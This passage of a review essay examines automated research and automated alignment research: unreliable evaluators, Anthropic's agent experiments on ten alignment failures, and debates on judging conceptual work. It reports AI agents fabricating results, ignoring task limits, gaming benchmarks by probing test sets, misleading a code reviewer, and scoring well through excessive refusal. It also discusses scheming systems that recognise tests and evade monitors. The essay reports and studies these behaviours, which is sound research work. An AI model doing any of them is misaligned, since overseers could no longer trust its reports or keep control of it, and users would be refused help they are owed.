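The study covers only prompting methods, and its AI ideas came from a 2024 model that is now far behind the best, so its results are a poor guide to how good AI ideas are today. Its finding about evaluation is more likely to last. In most cases, scores given before the experiments correlated only weakly with scores given afterward. For the AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so choosing the ideas rated most exciting would probably have led to less exciting papers.

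Experts can also underrate an idea. Dharna and colleagues mention automated searches that proposed physics experiments that researchers first dismissed as impossible but later validated. A search that kept only ideas with high review scores would have discarded those experiments.

### When AI also runs the experiments

Sakana AI's AI Scientist tries to automate research from the idea to the finished paper and its review. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes how the second version starts with a working prototype, tunes it, pursues the main research questions, and then tests which parts of the method matter. At each stage, it searches across several branches of experiments, drops those whose code fails, uses a model to check the figures, and passes the best branch to the next stage.

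An automated reviewer can then score the finished paper in minutes, but the score is only as reliable as the reviewer. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that reviews by language models overemphasize technical validity and underemphasize novelty compared with expert reviews. A search guided by such reviews would tend to produce sound papers with little new in them. A reviewer that reads only the paper also cannot tell whether the experiments took place as described.

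This matters because AI agents sometimes invent results. Akhbari cites an audit from the benchmark MLR-Bench in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in 8 of 10 tasks. With only ten tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%. He also cites 103 cases, collected by the AI evaluation organisation METR, in which advanced models bypassed or ignored a task's limits without being told to. These are only the known cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

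Akhbari calls the harm from selecting on an unreliable score the "overfitting tax". As with rare exploits, the risk grows with the total number of attempts scored, regardless of the number of rounds. Akhbari offers the term as part of a vocabulary and does not measure the harm. One remedy he mentions is to look for exploits during the search and strengthen the evaluator as they appear.

People who know a problem well can check research more strictly than an automated reviewer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents work on two questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that an agent can complete the engineering without producing research that experts on the question accept.

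### The price of an independent check

Carrying out an idea is a much better test than reading it, but it costs far more. Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour and $600 for finishing, plus $50 for each review. That comes to about $2,850 per idea, before computing costs, for small projects that need no laboratory. Testing all 4,000 rough ideas for a single topic at that rate would cost about $11 million and take 400,000 hours of work. A search can therefore carry out only a few of its candidates, and a less reliable test has to select them.

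Replication has a similar problem, and its value depends on how careful the replicating laboratories are. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, about 64 of every 100 positive results from laboratories with an effort of 75 would be true. If equally careful laboratories repeated all 100 studies once, they would confirm about 51 of the true results and 2 of the false ones, so about 97% of the confirmed results would be true. They would also fail to confirm 13 true results, which is one reason to be cautious about punishing scientists for a single failed replication. If every laboratory had an effort of only 15, only about 64% of the confirmed results would be true. Replication therefore becomes a less reliable check as a field becomes less careful and produces more false results.

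Replication is also rare. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that researchers replicate less than 1% of psychological studies. A successful replication shows that a finding is probably true, but the finding may still be trivial.

Si and colleagues suggest training a model on the results of past experiments to predict how ideas will turn out, and feeding new results back into an evolutionary search. This would be like revising a protein predictor with fresh measurements, and it would give the search better information than opinions about written proposals. But once a search selects on experimental results, those results are no longer an independent check on the search. If AI agents run the experiments and some fabricate results, the search will favour the fabrications that score best, so people would still have to repeat a sample of the winning experiments.

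## Automated alignment research: work with no agreed score

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend. Part of it concerns systems more capable than any that exist, so researchers can't yet test their ideas on them the way a laboratory can eventually test whether a drug kills cancer cells. Once those systems exist, a mistake may do serious harm before anyone notices it.

Some researchers want AI to do much of this work. In 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. Episode 24 of the AXRP podcast (2023), an interview with Leike, describes the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher at about human level and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. Leike calls such a system an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adopts the term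 and argues that humans may run out of time without one if AI speeds up the development of more capable AI while safety work still depends on a few slow humans.

An AI researcher that costs a few dollars an hour could produce thousands of proposals, and someone would then have to pick the good ones. This is a generate-and-select search, so its results depend on the evaluator.

### Metrics, proofs and arguments

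Some alignment research has a metric. For example, a team that wants a model to flatter users less can count the model's flattering answers before and after training. Carlsmith calls such work "number go up" research. Many other experiments need more interpretation, but he thinks scientists have a good record of judging such experiments because scientists can make predictions and run further experiments.

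Formal proofs are also fairly easy to check, but a correct proof may still be a poor guide to real systems. For example, Kwa and colleagues proved that heavy-tailed errors can defeat a KL penalty, but needed measurements to find out whether real reward models have such errors.

Carlsmith reserves the term "conceptual research" for work that neither experiments nor proofs can settle at the time when people have to judge it. One example is an argument that a safety method will still work on a far more capable system. People can evaluate such an argument only by thinking about it and debating it, as they do in philosophy and politics, where Carlsmith considers the human record weak. The term refers to how people evaluate the work, not how much thought it takes, so relativity would not count, even though it was a conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions.

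### Ten failures with benchmarks

The largest test so far of research with a metric comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery, power seeking and following instructions hidden in a document.

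For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature and the results so far, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results from that method. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result for all five agents to see.

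Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. The score for one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. A method that leaves one benchmark unimproved scores 0, so an agent can't win by doing very well on an easy benchmark and ignoring a hard one.

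Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents improved the score on all ten failures, and that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap.

The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check was lenient because its tests were small and could miss a drop of about 11 points. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

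### Checks that the search had not used

Chen and colleagues hid one further benchmark for each failure from the agents, and the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten of these. They then used the results to help choose which methods to test further, so they used Petri for the later tests. In Petri, one language model holds long, adversarial conversations with the target model, and another scores the target's behaviour. By this measure, the chosen methods made the models safer for almost every failure and length of conversation. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

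Petri was independent of the search, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as both auditor and judge, so an error common to Claude models could have affected the result.

For two failures, the researchers ran Petri on methods from across the ranking, not just the winner. Scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Method's place in the search ranking | Deception | Prompt injection (obeying hidden instructions) |
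|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Bottom tenth | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in conversational safety came from reaching the middle of the benchmark ranking, and higher scores brought little or no further gain. Selection on an imperfect score could produce this pattern, but Chen and colleagues also suggest that such small models may already have been behaving about as safely as they could learn to. With four methods per failure, they can't tell which explanation is right, or whether the gains do stop.

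The number of benchmarks a team worked on mattered a great deal. When a team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and made the model worse on a third. Methods also failed to carry over to other benchmarks for three teams that each worked on a single benchmark for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

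A model can also look safe by refusing to help. In a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once, using scores from Petri. The researchers had expected some candidates to score well by refusing, so they set a rule in advance to exclude any that refused too many harmless requests. The rule excluded the highest-scoring candidate, which reached 48.0 and which the search would otherwise have picked. The best candidate that passed scored 21.6. Of 73 rejected candidates, 69 failed the test for excessive refusal.

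### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

The people never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' winner was the best of about 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison, and they say that picking the highest of many noisy scores inflates the agents' result. The lack of feedback probably hurt the people more because of the scoring rule, which gave an idea 0 if it failed to improve even one benchmark. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above 0.

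In Anthropic's summary, the winners of several agent searches closed an average of 85% of the gap for deception, while the ideas of six human researchers closed an average of 20%. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, which would mean that proposal closed roughly two-thirds of the gap.

The study gives good evidence about cost. Each agent used about $4 of language-model time an hour, so five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding the graphics chips. The researchers paid people $150 an hour, or up to $1,200 for one idea. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, let agents find promising methods, and then refine those methods.

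In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, its best method had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Petri both guided the search and measured the result, so the 65% is less reliable than the results for the small models.

### Gaming the benchmarks

After the runs, a monitoring model read records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved misleading the reviewer about a forbidden plan. Some cases fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it addressed, and none became a reported result.

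The monitor could count only the cheating it recognised. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8's attempts to cheat still tend to appear in its reasoning, but that this may not be true of future models.

Chen and colleagues say that their findings apply only to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. They first published the work under a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title describes the work more fairly by dropping "Reliably" and adding "Well-characterized".

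### Earlier experiments

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduced flattery, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described a more ambitious experiment on how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

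Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is the strong student's accuracy when it learns from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the best accuracy is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

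Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But the agents could submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked and see the score each time, so their search had feedback from the test set.

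Some agents exploited this by trying many random starting points and keeping the luckiest. Others changed a single prediction and checked whether the score rose or fell, which revealed the correct answer for that example. On math problems, one agent found that the most common answer was often right, so it hardly needed the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these exploits, and the agents found new ones after each patch.

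The researchers then tried two of the agents' ideas on new tasks. The best idea worked for both mathematics and programming, while the other worked only for mathematics. When they adapted one of the agents' best ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they had not found the right way to apply it, but say the agents' ideas tend to rely on features of the data and models used to find them.

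Wen and colleagues also had an early impression, which they did not test at full scale, that evolutionary search was a poor way to choose the next idea. When an idea scores badly, an evolutionary algorithm that uses only the score may drop that whole line of work, while an agent that reads the training records may find a faulty setting and fix it.

### Is judging research easier than doing it?

Conceptual work has no benchmark to improve, so the proposal depends on whether people, perhaps with help from AI, can recognise good arguments.

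Leike is the best-known defender of the view that evaluating work is easier than producing it. An essay of his, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, lists this as one of five reasons for optimism. Wei's claim that AI improves fastest on tasks that are easy to verify depends on a similar difference in difficulty. Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* discusses exceptions, such as that encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and that writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a scribble is genuine. But he claims that judging is easier than producing in academic research, including alignment research.

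Carlsmith considers a further argument for this side, that anyone who thinks people could solve the alignment problem without AI must also think people would recognise a solution. He replies that the argument covers only solutions written by people. A scientist usually has good reason to believe a colleague is trying to do honest work, but may not have the same evidence about an AI system. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so the work of an AI that matched the top experts would still be good only by some experts' standards.

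The opposing view is that selection changes which errors people have to find. In a discussion of Leike's proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter argued that choosing strategies that look promising to reviewers also favours strategies that fool them. The commenter added, "Evaluation is not actually easier than generation, when Goodhart is the main problem". Another participant replied that it is unclear how large a problem Goodhart's law is for alignment research.

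Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute develop the objection in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). Their argument applies even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the research. An AI trained to satisfy reviewers will mostly make the mistakes that reviewers miss, and some of these may be unlike human mistakes. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under examination that it is being tested. Human reviewers might not think to look for this, and they would have far more papers to read.

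A simple calculation partly supports both sides. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 papers are flawed, 180 obviously and 20 subtly, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious flaws but only 10% of the subtle ones. Review then leaves 18 papers of each kind. The share of flawed papers falls from 20% to about 4%, but half of the remaining flaws are subtle. If AI researchers learn from the accepted papers and repeat their flaws at the same rates, a second review lowers the share to about 2%, but nine in ten of the remaining flaws are subtle, and the same reviewers would miss most of them.

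This calculation assumes that a subtle flaw gives a paper no advantage. But when reviewers pick the few most convincing papers from thousands, a flaw that hides a difficulty may make a paper more likely to be picked. In that case, stricter selection increases the share of flawed papers among those picked, as it does with rare exploits.

Another problem, raised by readers of Carlsmith's essay, is that a person has nothing specific to check when an AI reviewer reports no gaps in an argument. If the reviewer does point out a gap, a person can usually check whether it is real. Carlsmith takes some comfort in the strong reasons companies have to solve similar difficulties when they use AI for other research. He is less confident about conceptual work, where experiments can't eventually show who was right.

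### A case that neither side can settle

Suppose a company wants to know whether its next AI system is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. An AI researcher submits ten papers, each describing a different test in which the system behaved honestly. All ten assume that a system's behaviour comes from a stable character acquired in training, so that a system that is honest in tests will also be honest when it has real power. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example.

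Suppose the company starts with a 20% suspicion of scheming, and an honest system would pass every test. If the assumption is right, a scheming system passes each test with a chance of one in three, independently of the others. If it is wrong, a scheming system can recognise the tests and passes them all. The chance that the system is scheming then depends almost entirely on how likely the assumption is to be wrong:

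| Chance that the shared assumption is wrong | Chance of scheming after ten passed tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 236,000 |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |

Ten more papers of the same kind would hardly change the last three rows. Even if every paper reported its own test correctly, a company that treated them as ten independent pieces of evidence would be far too confident.

One expert might put the chance at 1% because earlier models' characters have been stable in many situations, while another might put it at 50% because those models were worse at recognising tests, which makes their record weak evidence about a system that can recognise them. Both estimates are reasonable. The company could test the question directly by giving the system real power and seeing what it does, but it doesn't want to do that until it knows the answer.

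Leike's side can reply that the table is some progress, because a reviewer who would never have written the ten papers can still notice their shared assumption. But noticing the assumption doesn't establish how likely it is to be wrong. If the company rewards AI researchers for papers that its reviewers accept, it will favour the researchers who make the assumption sound safest.

Scientific fields have made such mistakes before. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light waves, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory led them to give it up. Physicists had decades to correct their mistake, but people who deploy a dangerous system because of a mistaken argument may not get a chance to correct theirs.

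### Debate as an aid to judges

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides which has the better case. Each system has a reason to attack the weakest step in the other's case, so the judge may only need to decide whether that step holds rather than check a long argument in full.

Debate has helped judges in experiments where the researchers already knew the answers. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, language models that could read a story argued for different answers to a question about it. Human judges who had not read the story picked the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. But the debaters could quote the story, and a program confirmed that the quotations were real, whereas models debating a future AI system would have no such text to quote.

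The method assumes that an honest debater can usually expose a false argument in a way the judge will understand. It could fail if experts disagree about the decisive step. Two systems debating the ten papers would probably soon reach the question whether character is stable, and the judge would be no better able to answer it than the two experts.

Bowkis and colleagues identify another difficulty, which is that a safety assessment combines many uncertain findings, and its conclusion depends on how correlated their errors are. Debate breaks a claim into steps that combine by simple logic, so one false step defeats the argument. In a safety assessment, the judge could get every paper right and still make the mistake in the table's first row. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods have no satisfactory way to deal with this.

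Other methods split a difficult judgment into smaller ones, or train AI systems to help people make them. These methods assume that the smaller judgments are easier. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, however well someone divided the task, and says human experts may one day be in the same position with superhuman research. He thinks AI work at the level of the best human experts should be substantially easier to judge, and an alignment MVP only has to produce work at that level.

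His main suggestion is to automate the experimental work first. AI systems could then run many experiments on debate and similar methods to learn which ones people should trust for conceptual questions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of test. Non-experts could use a method to judge questions that experts can already answer, or AI systems could work on finished research projects whose results are too recent to be in their training data. Either test would measure a success rate, but people would still have to assume that the method works as well on questions that no expert can answer.

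### Selecting on questions with known answers

Carl Shulman, a researcher who works on the long-term effects of AI, proposes selecting ways of reasoning instead of individual arguments. *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post by Bentham's Bulldog for the research organisation Forethought, describes the plan. Developers would train several highly capable AI systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or rules for forming beliefs. One might give more weight to simple theories, and another to intuitions about particular cases. The developers would then test the systems on questions with checkable answers in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and ask the best one the questions whose answers nobody can check.

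The post is about philosophy, but conceptual alignment research has the same difficulty. An advantage of the plan is that a system doesn't have to persuade anyone to win, and it loses marks for a wrong forecast however well it argues. Such scoring could have corrected the experts who rated AI research ideas too highly before the experiments.

The plan assumes that the rules that work best on checkable questions also work best on uncheckable ones. Bentham's Bulldog admits that this may be false. Success in science may depend mostly on finding simple theories that fit the data, while answering moral questions correctly may depend on starting with the right intuitions. Two systems could then score equally on every checkable question but disagree on all the rest, and their scores would give no basis for choosing between them.

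AlphaEvolve's tiling problem is a small example of such a failure. A program selected using only perfect-square sizes was not always optimal on other sizes, and the mathematicians found this out because they could check those sizes too.

One possible safeguard is to trust only answers that several successful systems agree on. Agreement is good evidence if the systems' errors are independent, but systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. The two LLM judges of literature reviews agreed with each other even on qualities where they often disagreed with the experts.

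Bentham's Bulldog also describes a "ladder", in which philosophers grade the reasoning of AI systems, the best of those systems grade the next generation, and so on. The ladder depends on Leike's claim being true at every step, because each grader has to recognise reasoning better than its own. If the philosophers prefer elegant arguments, that preference could pass to every later generation, and the grades would keep rising.

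Developers could test part of Shulman's assumption before relying on it. They could rank and select systems using only mathematics and physics, have them forecast events over the following year, and see whether the ranking holds. If it did not, there would be little reason to trust it on philosophy. If it did, that would be evidence that the ranking transfers between checkable subjects, but developers would still have to judge whether it transfers to questions they can't check.
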